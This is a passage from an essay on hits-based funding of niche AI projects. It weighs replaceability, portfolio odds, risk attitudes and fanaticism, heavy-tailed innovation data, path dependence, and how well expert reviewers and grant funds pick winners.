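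Size alone seems unlikely to make hits replaceable. Revenue that outsiders can foresee is a better warning sign, so an augmentation tool for millions of paying office workers is a poor candidate for hits-based funding, even if it would be a very large success.

### What a small funder faces

Even if the expected value is good, a funder with little money will probably never see a hit. The chance of at least one hit in n independent grants is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 2%, ten grants cost $2 million and give an 18% chance of at least one hit. A 50% chance takes 35 grants, and a 95% chance takes about 149, which would cost almost $30 million.

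Those figures include hits that would have happened anyway. If r = 0.5 means that half of all hits are entirely replaceable and the other half not at all, the chance that a given grant produces a hit that would not have happened otherwise is 1%. It takes 299 grants to have a 95% chance of at least one such hit.

A small funder also learns very little from failure. Ten grants would produce no hits 82% of the time if the 2% estimate is correct, and 98% of the time if the true chance is 0.2%. A run of 149 grants without a hit is much better evidence, because it is about 15 times as likely if the true chance is 0.2% than if it is 2%.

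A funder's attitude to risk determines whether an 82% chance of achieving nothing should deter them. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) illustrate this in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* with a choice between saving ten lives for certain and an even chance of saving nine or eleven. A risk-neutral person thinks the options are equally good, while a risk-averse person prefers the certain ten.

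Donors have good reason to be risk-neutral. Investors have reason to fear losses because a second million dollars usually improves someone's life less than the first, but the eleventh person saved matters as much as the tenth. A small funder who cares about results rather than credit can also treat its grants as part of a larger portfolio that includes other funders' grants. If 15 funders each make ten independent grants, each with a 2% chance of success, any one funder will probably have no hits, but together they have a 95% chance of at least one.

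Not everyone accepts that rational people must be risk-neutral about value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion among four major challenges to expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice. Beckstead and Thomas describe the best-defended alternative, Lara Buchak's, which gives extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. A simple version squares the chance of doing at least as well as each possible outcome.

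If r is 0.5, each hit adds $50 million. Squaring turns a 2% chance into 0.04%, so a single grant is worth $20,000, a tenth of its cost. Ten grants together are worth about $1.7 million, still less than their $2 million cost, but 149 grants are worth about $102 million and cost $30 million. This risk-averse funder should therefore refuse to make ten grants on their own but be willing to pay for ten as part of the 149. Much of the disagreement about risk is about whose portfolio to count, and a small donor can avoid it by contributing to a pooled fund.

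Funders also have practical reasons for caution. If a fund's supporters leave after ten failures, it will never make the later grants that might have succeeded. Coefficient Giving also notes that failed high-risk bets can have real downsides, and a funder should subtract these from the expected value.

All of these portfolio figures assume that projects succeed or fail independently. Augmentation tools may not, because the same event could make them all fail. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the large AI companies will soon include equally good tools in their assistants for free. If they do, no project becomes a hit; otherwise, each has a 4% chance. Each project's overall chance is still 2%, so the expected value is unchanged. With ten grants, the chance of at least one hit falls only from 18% to 17%. With 149 grants, it falls from 95% to just under 50%, and more grants of the same kind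 cannot raise it above 50%.

Correlation is therefore mainly a problem for large funders, who could otherwise reduce their risk by making many grants. They can lower the correlation by backing some projects that would do well if the companies entered these niches, such as independent tests of those companies' assistants. The small funder can do the same, but with only ten grants, ordinary bad luck is the bigger danger.

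### When the probabilities are very small

A 2% chance is too large to raise the philosophical problems that tiny probabilities pose for expected value. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* says that a chance of one in 100 is definitely not suspicious, and suggests one in a million as a cautious place to start worrying. The post points out that most people consider it sensible for pilots to rehearse for engine failure, although the chance of a failure on a typical flight is perhaps between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000.

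But suppose someone asks for $0.2 million for a project with a one-in-ten-million chance of averting a catastrophe that would cost $20 trillion. The gross expectation is $2 million, the same as before. By the formula, this project is as good as the fact-checker, but many people would disagree.

Philosophers use "fanaticism" or "recklessness" to describe preferring an arbitrarily tiny chance of a large enough benefit to any certain good. Beckstead and Thomas show how a person might be led there. A devil visits a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers a series of trades, each of which multiplies the number of years by ten and cuts the chance of getting them by 0.1%. Each trade looks attractive, but after 50,000 of them, the chance of getting any extra life is less than one in a billion trillion.

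Beckstead and Thomas prove that only three responses are possible. The reckless response is to accept the final ticket. The timid response is to refuse, at some point, even a slight fall in probability, however much the payoff grows. The third is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Timidity has odd results, though it may sound like common sense. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a raffle with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. If the prize changes so that a winning ticket saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 lives otherwise, the raffle is surely better. Each further round multiplies the larger number by ten and takes one life from the smaller. After 1,000 rounds, there is a 9.9% chance of saving an enormous number of people, and otherwise no one is saved. A timid theory may have to imply that this is no better than the original raffle, even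 though every step seemed to improve it.

A more direct solution is to ignore very small chances. Bradley Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that people should discount them to zero, whatever is at stake. But the size of a chance depends on how finely one describes the outcome. A 2% chance of a successful fact-checker can be divided into 2,000 separate chances of one in 100,000, each for a different set of newspapers adopting it in a different order. Someone who ignored each of those would ignore the whole project. Beckstead and Thomas suggest looking instead at the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome, but they think the revised rule is still implausibly timid.

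Some philosophers conclude that accepting fanaticism is less bad than rejecting it. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, considers a donor who can spend $2,000 either on preventing one death from malaria for certain or on speculative physics with a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible. He admits that choosing the physics seems wrong, but argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism must accept something worse, such as letting a choice between two charities depend on what happened in ancient Egypt. He also doubts that we should put much trust in intuitions about small chances, since jurors are as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match is one in 100 as when it is one in a million. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, agrees that nobody can satisfy the intuition against fanaticism in full generality, because it conflicts with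 other plausible principles.

A funder can be wary of the one-in-ten-million project without settling this debate, because the estimate itself may be unreliable. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues that it is sometimes reasonable to round very small probabilities to zero, because the evidence is too coarse to determine them. A commenter on *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* makes a related distinction. The chance that one vote decides a large election is tiny, but it comes from a well-understood model. An estimate that multiplies five guesses, each of which could be ten times too high, could be 100,000 times too high.

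Coefficient Giving asks its staff to forecast the odds that grants will succeed and tracks the results. This can work for chances of around 2%, since a funder who makes 149 grants without a hit has good reason to think the estimate was too high. Testing a one-in-ten-million estimate the same way would take about 30 million grants, so a funder could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 for an entire career without finding out.

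## Whether influence on technology is heavy-tailed

In a reply to the Mechanize essay, Ilija Lichkovski argues that determinists wrongly assume influence is spread evenly across people and moments. Lichkovski believes it follows a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution in which each tenfold increase in size makes cases rarer by a constant factor. On this view, a few scientists produce most scientific progress, and a few moments determine what happens for decades.

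Lichkovski's main examples are two Soviet officers. On 26 September 1983, an early-warning system showed five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov had orders to report the attack to his superiors, which Lichkovski thinks would have triggered full nuclear retaliation. Petrov correctly judged it a false alarm; a satellite had malfunctioned. During the Cuban missile crisis, Vasili Arkhipov cast the only vote against firing a nuclear torpedo while his submarine was under attack from depth charges.

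If these accounts are accurate, both men were hard to replace, since another officer in the same post might have followed orders. But averting a launch differs from steering a technology. A nuclear war would have set back all technologies, without favouring one over another. Steering also takes more cooperation. Arkhipov could stop a launch by refusing, but a team with a new fact-checker needs engineers, funders and editors to agree.

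Lichkovski's example of printing is more relevant. Chinese printers had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but casting thousands of characters was difficult, so the invention changed far less in China than in Europe. *Human agency at stake* replies that the writing system affected only the length of the delay, since movable type won in the end. The post gives a similar account of the submarine. Cornelius Drebbel built the first navigable one in 1620, but it lacked adequate propulsion and life support, and nobody used submarines in combat for almost two centuries.

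This answer is a large concession, because it means a funder gets credit for the length of a lead. A two-century lead could then be very valuable even if every society ends up with the same machines. But Drebbel's lead had very little value, because hardly anyone could use what he had built. An invention has large influence only if it is useful when it appears and rivals are slow to match it. Neither side offers data on how often both conditions are met.

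### What the data on success measure

*Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes* (Scherer and Harhoff, 2000) examines eight data sets on innovations from companies and universities. The top 10% of cases accounted for between 48% and 93% of the financial returns. A companion paper, *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation* (Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies, 2000), gives the details.

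| Sample | Cases | Measure of value | Share of the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| German inventions with patents | 772 | Profits, from surveys and interviews | 88% |
| American inventions with German patents | 222 | Profits, from surveys and interviews | 81–85% |
| Harvard's licensed patents | 118 | Royalties | 84% |
| Six American universities' licensed patents | 350–466 a year | Royalties | 91.5–93% |
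| Venture investments (two samples) | 383 and 670 | Gain or loss in value | 62% and 59% |
| Newly listed technology companies | 110 | Share value in 1995 | 62% |
| New drugs (two samples) | 98 and 66 | Estimated profits | 55% and 48% |

The surveys probably understate the unevenness among all patents, because they cover only patents whose owners had paid over 16,000 marks in fees to keep them in force for the full term. Scherer and Harhoff conclude that nobody should judge a technology programme harshly for having many failures, and that a programme often has to support many projects to be fairly confident of a notable success. Karnofsky made a similar case for hits-based giving 16 years later.

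But all these samples measure success, not influence. A patent is a legal right to exclude rivals, so it can be especially valuable when rivals are close behind. Bell's telephone patent counts as a huge hit by this measure, even though Elisha Gray filed papers for a similar device on the same day.

In principle, accounting for replaceability could remove the heavy tail. Suppose one product is worth $91 million and nine others are worth $1 million each, so the largest has 91% of the total value. If its replaceability is 0.99 and that of the others is 0.1, each of the ten adds about $0.9 million that would not have existed otherwise, and influence is almost even. Influence could also be uneven when earnings are equal. Ten teams might earn the same amount, while one of them publishes a file format that the whole industry adopts.

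An uneven distribution also doesn't guarantee a good return. Scherer and colleagues calculated that $1,000 invested in each of the 110 newly listed companies would have grown to a total of $534,580 by the end of 1995, with Adobe, Concord Computing and Amgen making up 39% of it. The same money in an index of the whole NASDAQ would have grown to $501,908. The researchers' initial search had missed Microsoft, where $1,000 would have become $129,958. Including it would have raised the portfolio's lead over the index from about 7% to 31%.

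Scherer and colleagues modelled how the number of cases falls as their value rises, using the formula N = kV⁻ᵃ, where N is the number of cases worth at least V, and k and a are constants. If a is 1, cases worth at least ten times as much are a tenth as common. For the most valuable university patents, a was about 0.65, so patents worth at least ten times as much were between a fifth and a quarter as common. This means that the few most valuable patents are together worth more than the many below them. If a pattern like this continued without limit, the average value would never converge, however many cases were added.

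The earlier portfolio calculations gave every hit the same value of $100 million. If hits vary this much in value, a funder who makes 149 grants will probably get a hit but still cannot predict their total value. Scherer and Harhoff found the returns too uneven for even a large portfolio to remove much of the uncertainty.

The pattern may not continue without limit. Scherer and colleagues found that a log-normal distribution, which also has a heavy tail but whose average eventually settles, fit most of their samples best. Statisticians often struggle to tell log-normal and power-law distributions apart. *Collection of existing material on 'impact being heavy-tailed'*, a list of research on the subject, cites work by Clauset and colleagues in which data on wars, cities and citations were consistent with either. The case for hits-based funding depends only on a heavy tail, so it can hold even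 if Lichkovski is wrong about power laws.

The choice of measure makes a larger difference. *The size distribution of innovations revisited* gives estimates of a between about 0.6 and 1 for financial returns, but between 3 and 5 for citations that patents receive from later patents. Cases ten times as large are therefore only 4 to 10 times as rare by financial returns, but 1,000 to 100,000 times as rare by citations. This counts against the first premise, because citations by later inventors are arguably closer to influence on technology than profits are. But a citation from a trivial patent counts as much as one from a patent that starts an industry, so citation counts may understate some of the largest effects.

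Venture capital, which Karnofsky used as an analogy, also has heavy-tailed returns. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) examined American startups that first received venture capital between 1985 and 2009. About 55% ended at a loss, while the 6% that returned more than five times the investment produced about half of the gross returns. Many sale prices were missing, but the result held under a wide range of assumptions about them. *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen, 2026) measured the growth of 26,522 startups between funding rounds and also found a heavy tail, although investors' portfolios resembled random picks.

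These figures measure what investors earned. In 1999 the venture capital firm Sequoia put $12.5 million into Google, and by 2005 its stake was worth over $4 billion. Kleiner Perkins invested the same amount that year and might have put in more if Sequoia had declined. A donor in Sequoia's place would also have had to ask how much worse search would have been if people had kept using Yahoo and AltaVista until someone else improved it.

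### Citations and absent scientists

Scientific citations are just as uneven, even among one scientist's papers. Frahm and Shepelyansky (2026), in *Gini coefficient of scientists and universities*, found that the top 10% of a leading scientist's articles receive 71% of the citations on average, and the top 1% receive 30%. At universities such as Princeton and Cambridge, the top 10% of scientists receive about 65% of the citations. Across the statistics journals that *StatCite* (2026) covers, a fifth of the articles receive about 80% of the citations.

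A citation shows that someone noticed a paper or wanted to appear to have noticed it, and prominence itself attracts citations. Gomez, Herman and Parigi (2022), in *Leading countries in global science increasingly receive more citations than other countries*, compared citations with the wording of abstracts in nearly 20 million papers. Scientists increasingly cited work from leading countries more than its similarity to their own work would predict, and cited similar work from other countries less. Part of the heavy tail in citations therefore reflects the country a paper came from.

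A better test of influence is what happens to a field after a leading scientist dies. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin) studied the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died prematurely. The scientists' collaborators published far fewer papers in those fields afterwards. Other researchers published 8.6% more on average, and their additional papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited.

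This is evidence that eminent scientists affect the direction of a field, since different people enter it after they die. It is also evidence that they are replaced, often by people who do important work. But an average over eminent scientists cannot show whether a few of them had far more influence than the rest. The premise requires some deaths to change a field enormously and most to change it very little.

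### How concentrated AI's own progress has been

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to work out which inventions reduced the computing needed to train a language model to a given level of performance. Open Philanthropy was among their funders.

The researchers first changed one component of small models at a time, such as the method for adjusting the model during training. Most changes reduced the computing needed by less than half. They then compared how two whole designs improve with more computing: the LSTM, a common design for language models before 2017, and the Transformer, which replaced it and underlies today's large language models. The Transformer's advantage grew as computing increased.

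Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the computing that leading developers used in 2023 and estimated a total saving of about 3,360 times. Switching from the LSTM to an early Transformer accounted for a factor of 352, and Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing computing between a larger model and more training data, for another 3.7. Everything else accounted for about 2.6. Since these factors multiply, the researchers compared their logarithms. On that scale, the Transformer provides 72% of the gain, and the two innovations together provide 88%.

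The estimate relies on an extrapolation over five orders of magnitude, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls heroic. The article also suggests that better data may explain much of the progress usually credited to algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with combinations of publicly available methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025 to test the role of data. Better data reduced the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 12, while better model designs and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

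The two findings are more compatible than they look. Patel and Han started from GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so their comparison leaves out the largest innovation that Gundlach and colleagues identified. One reading is that a single invention brought a large jump and many smaller improvements followed, a good number of them in collecting and filtering data. Patel and Han also think the main value of later model research was to make very large training runs possible, a benefit their small experiments could not capture.

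Training efficiency is a closer measure of influence than profits or citations, because it reflects what an invention allowed other people to do. But Gundlach and colleagues compare the Transformer with the LSTM, and the Transformer's counterfactual impact depends on what people would have used by 2023 if its inventors had worked on something else. If another team would have found an equally good design in 2019, most of the 352-fold gain would have arrived anyway. Cheaper training also helps the makers of autonomous agents as much as the makers of augmentation tools, so even a very large gain in efficiency may not steer technology toward either.

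Niche projects face a further difficulty, because the biggest inventions have mainly benefited developers who could afford to use them at scale. With the small amount of computing used in some of their experiments, Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain at perhaps 20 times, not 3,360. A small team might still invent something of this kind, but a large lab would be better placed to find out how good it was. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* also treats the importance of such inventions as weak evidence against extrapolating from earlier algorithmic progress.

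### How a small input could become pivotal

None of these data sets shows that counterfactual effects on the direction of technology are heavy-tailed, so the case that they are has to rely partly on mechanisms that could give a small project a very large effect.

One possibility is that a project has to pass several stages, each of which multiplies the result of the last. Scherer and colleagues tested this with figures from Edwin Mansfield's research on projects at 16 companies. On average, a project had a 57% chance of meeting its technical goals, then a 65% chance of reaching the market, and then a 74% chance of earning an adequate return, for an overall success rate of 27%. But when they simulated three such stages for 156 firms, the top 10% took only 24% of the profits, far less than in any of the real samples.

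Tails become much heavier when luck compounds over more stages. Imagine that equally good projects all start with a value of 1, and that luck either doubles or halves each project's value at each of ten stages. The median project still ends at 1, but the luckiest 5.5% hold 68% of the total value. Scherer and colleagues found that the share prices of newly listed companies moved roughly like this, with close to random changes from month to month, and that the companies' values grew more uneven over the years.

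When the stages of a project multiply together, a small contribution can be pivotal because a zero at any stage makes the total zero. An accurate fact-checking tool is useless to newspapers whose contracts forbid them to connect it to their archives. A lawyer who drafts a workable licence for $20,000 could make the tool's full value available. The donor who paid the lawyer would deserve credit for all of that value only if nobody else would have solved the problem.

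Imitation can also enlarge a project's effect. Suppose a small team persuades five newspapers to show readers the sources behind every AI-written summary. If each newspaper that adopts the practice leads an average of 0.5 others to copy it, ten newspapers will eventually adopt it, including the original five. If the average is 0.9, the total is 50. A modest increase in the practice's appeal can therefore multiply its reach by five. But a practice that spreads so easily could probably have started at many other newspapers, which makes the original team easier to replace.

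Path dependence is the best reason to think that small events can change a technology's direction. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) models people choosing between technologies that improve as more people adopt them, and shows that chance events can lock an economy into one even if another would have been better. Knowing supply and demand is not enough to predict the winner, and ordinary taxes or subsidies may not be enough to displace it later.

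Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, is a good example. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* explains that a gauge becomes more valuable to a railway as more connecting lines use it. One railway's early choice of gauge can therefore influence its neighbours' choices, and through them the choices of railways further away.

Path dependence may be uncommon, though. Scherer and colleagues looked for it among 53 technology companies and found only six whose early share-price gains continued as it would predict. One was Microsoft, which benefited when IBM chose its operating system for personal computers. But share prices are a weak test. If investors expect a product to become the standard, they bid up the company's share price at once, and later changes can look random even while customers are becoming locked in.

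### The early urn and the late urn

A game with an urn shows why timing matters. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. Each draw makes that colour more likely to be drawn next time. The share of red balls eventually settles near a fixed value, which could be anywhere between 0 and 1.

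The expected final share always equals the starting share. With R red balls among N, the chance of drawing red is R/N, so the expected number of red balls after one draw is R + R/N. Dividing that by the new total of N + 1 gives R/N again. No draw changes the expected share, so it stays at its starting value of 1/2.

If a donor adds one red ball before the first draw, the urn holds two red balls and one blue, and red's expected final share rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If the urn already holds fifty of each colour, adding one red ball raises the expected share only to 51/101, or about 50.5%. The early ball therefore has about 34 times as much effect as the late one.

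| Effect of adding one red ball | Urn with one of each colour | Urn with fifty of each |
|---|---|---|
| Red's expected final share | 66.7% | 50.5% |
| Chance that red ends with a majority | 75% | 54% |
| Replaceability if someone else would have added the ball one draw later | 0.75 | 0.99 |

The last row shows how replaceability changes the result. If another donor would otherwise have added the ball to the early urn after the first draw, red's expected share would have been 62.5%, so the first donor's real contribution is about 4 percentage points, not 17. That is still far more than in the late urn, where adding the ball one draw earlier makes almost no difference.

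The game assumes that neither colour has an inherent advantage. Barnett and colleagues would reject this, because they expect automation to have an overwhelming advantage. Their view is more like an urn in which drawing blue adds two blue balls and drawing red adds only one red ball. Blue's share then approaches 100% however many red balls there were at the start. An extra red ball slows this but doesn't prevent it. Path dependence can therefore support the first premise only where the competing technologies are fairly evenly matched, or where the period before one of them wins is long enough to be valuable.

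In 2026, it looks late to influence the basic design of AI models. Transformers have been in use since 2017, and rich companies have built their products and computing systems around them. Forethought still sees a chance of lasting influence over AI paradigms (general approaches to building AI), because what people build next depends on the foundations they already have. But it acknowledges that some paradigms may win regardless, and that competing with rich developers may be very expensive. It thinks the more realistic option is to give promising paradigms a serious chance while they are still early.

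In March 2025, Forethought gave the example of preferring agents that put a language model inside an ordinary program, where people can follow the steps, over agents that developers train as a single system. It suggested that a small team could help the favoured paradigm by building an impressive demonstration or a test that lets developers compete on honesty. Patel and Han report that many of the gains of the past two years came from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes. A donor who wanted to steer developers away from reinforcement learning would now have less influence, because developers have already done much more work with it.

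The way people use AI seems less settled. Anthropic (2026) classified 52% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 as augmentation, in which the user and the AI work together, and 45% as automation, which had been ahead in the previous data. Augmentation had reached 53% by February 2026, according to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10 more and the gap is widening*.

An even split could come from an early urn or a late one, since one ball of each colour and fifty of each both give 50%. The five-percentage-point gain in augmentation between two reports is more informative, because it suggests that habits can still change quickly. But Anthropic added file creation and persistent memory to its product during that period, so a large company may have caused much of the shift. The figures also cover only conversations on one website, and leave out much of the work that agents do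 inside businesses.

Small teams probably have more influence over conventions that are beginning to form, such as how an agent asks for permission or how a fact-checker records its sources. AI may be making some of these easier to change later. If an agent can rewrite a newspaper's software in an afternoon, an early choice of programming tools will not lock the newspaper in. Shared data formats and readers' trust are harder to replace because many people must change at once.

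A project that joins a new convention early could have a large effect on its final form, but most new conventions will never be widely used, and shaping two thirds of a convention that nobody uses is worth nothing. If one new convention in 50 becomes important, a donor who backs one at random has a 2% chance of choosing an important one, and the project must still influence how that convention develops.

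## Whether likely hits can be recognised in advance

To benefit from a heavy tail, a funder has to find enough of the future hits while they are still proposals. Proposals that look much alike ex ante (before the outcomes are known) can turn out to differ enormously ex post (afterwards).

### Outcomes and forecasts

Suppose a funder receives 1,000 proposals for niche AI projects. Twenty would become hits worth $100 million each, and the rest would achieve nothing. If the funder chose 100 at random, it would expect two hits. A skilled reviewer picks the 100 that look best, and eight of those become hits.

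The reviewer has raised the hit rate from 2% to 8%. If each grant costs $0.2 million, its expected gross value rises from $2 million to $8 million, and the funder breaks even at a replaceability of 0.975 instead of 0.9. For the earlier fact-checker, worth $10 million a year to the public, the lead over the nearest rival needed to break even falls from a year to three months. Yet 92 of the reviewer's 100 choices still fail, and the reviewer has turned down 12 of the 20 hits.

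Good forecasts vary much less than outcomes because a forecast averages over everything that might happen to a project. Nobody could justify valuing one of these proposals at $100 million after reading it. The best 100 are worth $8 million each in expectation, and the other 900, which contain 12 hits, are worth about $1.3 million each. The best proposals are therefore worth six times as much as the rest in expectation, while the outcomes range from nothing to $100 million.

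Good forecasts can never be more spread out than outcomes, because the variance of outcomes (a measure of their spread) equals the variance of the forecasts plus the variance they leave unexplained. In this example, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is $14 million for outcomes and $2 million for forecasts. The reviewer's forecasts explain only about 2% of the variance in outcomes, but the reviewer has quadrupled the hit rate.

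Careful reviewing can be worth a lot of money. If hits have a replaceability of 0.9, 100 random grants add $20 million, while 100 chosen by the reviewer add $80 million. The funder could therefore spend up to $60,000 assessing each of the 1,000 proposals without losing money. This assumes that a reviewer can quadruple the hit rate, and that the hits a reviewer can spot are no easier to replace than the others.

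### What expert reviewers can tell

Some of the best evidence on expert selection comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest funder of biomedical research. Panels of scientists score the applications, and each receives a percentile rank, with 0 as the best. Li and Agha compared these ranks with the results of 137,215 NIH grants funded between 1980 and 2008, adjusting for the field, the year and the applicant's record. A rank about ten points worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 22% fewer papers among the most-cited 0.1% of their year.

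The panels had therefore noticed something that an applicant's CV did not show, and their ranks predicted exceptional papers better than they predicted ordinary citations. Grants ranked near 0 produced about one more exceptional paper per 20 grants than those ranked near 10. That is a large relative gain, because the average is only about one such paper per 20 grants.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016), drew a gloomier conclusion from the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants with ranks of 20 or better, since the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Among these, the ranks explained about 1% of the variance in productivity. Given one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, choosing by rank would identify the more-cited grant 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the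 1,987 grants with a perfect rank, 17% led to no citations.

The 54% figure is a better guide than the 1% of variance explained, since even the imaginary reviewer explained only 2%. That reviewer would correctly rank a hit above a failure about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. Real panels seem to be weaker than that once they have removed the poor applications, although Fang and colleagues tested whether the ranks could separate the top half from the bottom half, not whether they could identify the top 2%. Neither analysis includes applications that the NIH rejected, so the two analyses can't show how many future hits the panels turned away.

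Startups resemble niche AI projects more closely than medical research does. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs a mentoring service that sends short, standardised summaries of new ventures to more than 100 experienced entrepreneurs and executives, who say which ones they would like to mentor. Scott, Shu and Lubynsky (2015), in *Are "Better" Ideas More Likely to Succeed?*, followed 652 of these ventures. The service usually gave a venture two to four mentors regardless of how many had volunteered, so popular ideas did not get much more help than unpopular ones. Overall, 22.4% of the ventures reached the market, and those that attracted one standard deviation more interest were 3.8 percentage points more likely to do so.

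The average combines sectors with different results. *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation* (2020), the published version of the research, covers 537 ventures. Experts could tell stronger ventures from weaker ones in hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices, but not in consumer products, consumer web and mobile, or enterprise software. This matters for AI tools because some of them, such as a fact-checker for newspapers, are enterprise software.

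The experts had not met the founders, so a funder who interviews the team and tries a prototype may do better. But the experts were predicting a much easier outcome than a hit, since a venture only had to start selling its product. A funder of augmentation tools should therefore want evidence before assuming a hit rate four times better than chance.

### The record of one hits-based fund

Few people have directly tested how well hits-based philanthropists select projects. Peter Hurford proposed a test in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* and offered to pay someone to carry it out. One version would have added up the biggest successes of the ten largest foundations between 1975 and 2000 and divided them by everything the foundations had spent. Hurford worried that without good selection, hits-based giving would amount to giving at random. He dropped the project in August 2017 because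 most foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and existing records typically began after 2000.

Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021) is a smaller test. The Long-Term Future Fund, one of the EA Funds, makes many speculative grants to individuals and small projects. Sempere searched online for the outcomes of 23 grants from two rounds, at least two years after the fund made them.

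| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants met or beat expectations. One gave $39,000 to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. His videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the following two years averaged 107,000. Sempere rated the result better than expected but pointed out that the videos matter mainly if they produce researchers, donors or some broader change, which is hard to measure.

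Grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do significantly better. Past work is easy to check in advance, which is encouraging for a funder. But other funders can check it too, so the finding is less encouraging for hits-based funding.

Sempere did most of the review with quick searches and without consulting many people, and he left out five further grants because of possible conflicts of interest. The six grants he had little information about received 36% of the money. Some of them may have failed, but a few of the grants he followed up on had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

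Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40%, evidently using a stricter standard than whether projects met expectations. He found this intuitively disappointing but thought it might show that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. Someone else could conclude from the same table that the fund was too cautious, because hits-based funders expect most projects to fail. If high and low success rates can both be read as favourable, it is hard to see what record would count against the fund.

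The success rate is the wrong figure to argue about because it leaves out the size of the successes. Sempere sorted the grants by how each one did against the fund's expectations. A video channel can beat expectations without being a hit, and a single grant could account for nearly all the good that the 23 did together. A funder that wants outsiders to judge its record should say beforehand what would count as a hit, how long one should take, and how many it expects.

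If a funder claims the reviewer's hit rate of 8%, the chance of no hits in 23 independent grants is 15%, so that result would be a mild reason to doubt the claim. After 36 grants, the chance falls to 5%. If the funder claims only 2%, the chance of no hits in 23 grants is 63%, and it takes about 149 grants to fall to 5%. A claim to be good at picking hits is therefore much easier to test than a claim that hits exist. Failures can count against a hits-based funder only if it has said what hit rate it expects.

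### The optimizer's curse

A funder who ranks proposals by estimated value and funds the best should expect them to be worth less, on average, than estimated, even if the estimates are too high no more often than too low. The proposal at the top of a ranking is often there partly because the funder overestimated it. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name.

In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero. Someone estimates each one with a random error whose standard deviation is 1, then chooses the option with the highest estimate. That estimate averages 0.85, so the chooser expects a gain from an option that is worth nothing. With 1,000 equally worthless options, the highest estimate would average about 3.2.

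The effect is weaker when the options' true values differ. If the true values of the three options are one standard deviation apart, the chooser picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen option by 0.54 on average. The original paper reported an overestimate of 0.22, but Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, traced the lower figure to a mistake in their simulation. As the differences between options grow, the overestimate shrinks more slowly than they first thought.

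Errors in estimates cause the most trouble for speculative projects. In *The best cause will disappoint you* (February 2026), the blogger titotal simulated a choice among 30 charities, half of them well studied and half speculative. Both groups were equally good on average and equally varied, but the errors in the speculative estimates were four times as large. A speculative charity ranked first 93% of the time, usually wrongly. A donor who ignored the speculative group would have saved nearly twice as many lives as one who trusted the ranking.

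Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards what one would have expected before looking at the proposal:

adjusted value = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior expectation, where α = 1 / (1 + (spread of errors ÷ spread of true values)²)

In titotal's simulation, α was 0.8 for the well-studied charities and 0.2 for the speculative ones. The correction improved the donor's choices, but titotal warns that outside a simulation nobody knows the spread of the true values or of the errors. The assumption that both are normally distributed may also be wrong. Heavy-tailed errors make the optimiser's curse worse, while a heavy tail in the true values makes it milder, because a real outlier can be much larger than the errors.

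A hits-based funder is estimating what a proposal is worth in expectation, so the relevant spread is that of good forecasts rather than the heavy-tailed spread of outcomes. In the example with 1,000 proposals, the average proposal is worth $2 million before any discount for replaceability, and the standard deviation of good forecasts is $2 million. Suppose the funder's errors have a standard deviation of $4 million, and one proposal seems to be worth $10 million. Then α is 0.2, and the adjusted value is $3.6 million. If the funder mistakenly used the $14 million spread of outcomes, α would be about 0.92 and the estimate would fall only to $9.4 million.

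The curse also affects judgements about replaceability. A funder who looks for projects nobody else would carry out will tend to choose projects whose rivals it has overlooked. If the funder estimates a project's replaceability at 0.9 and the true figure is 0.95, the project is worth half as much as it seemed.

### Karnofsky's working principles

Karnofsky thinks hits are probably hard to predict, but he does not think a funder should back whatever seems exciting. He looks for issues that are important, neglected and tractable (someone could make progress on them). He asks how much good a project would do if it fully achieved its aims, and how much damage it could do if it were misguided. He thinks the grantmaker should either study a field deeply or build a trusting relationship with someone who has.

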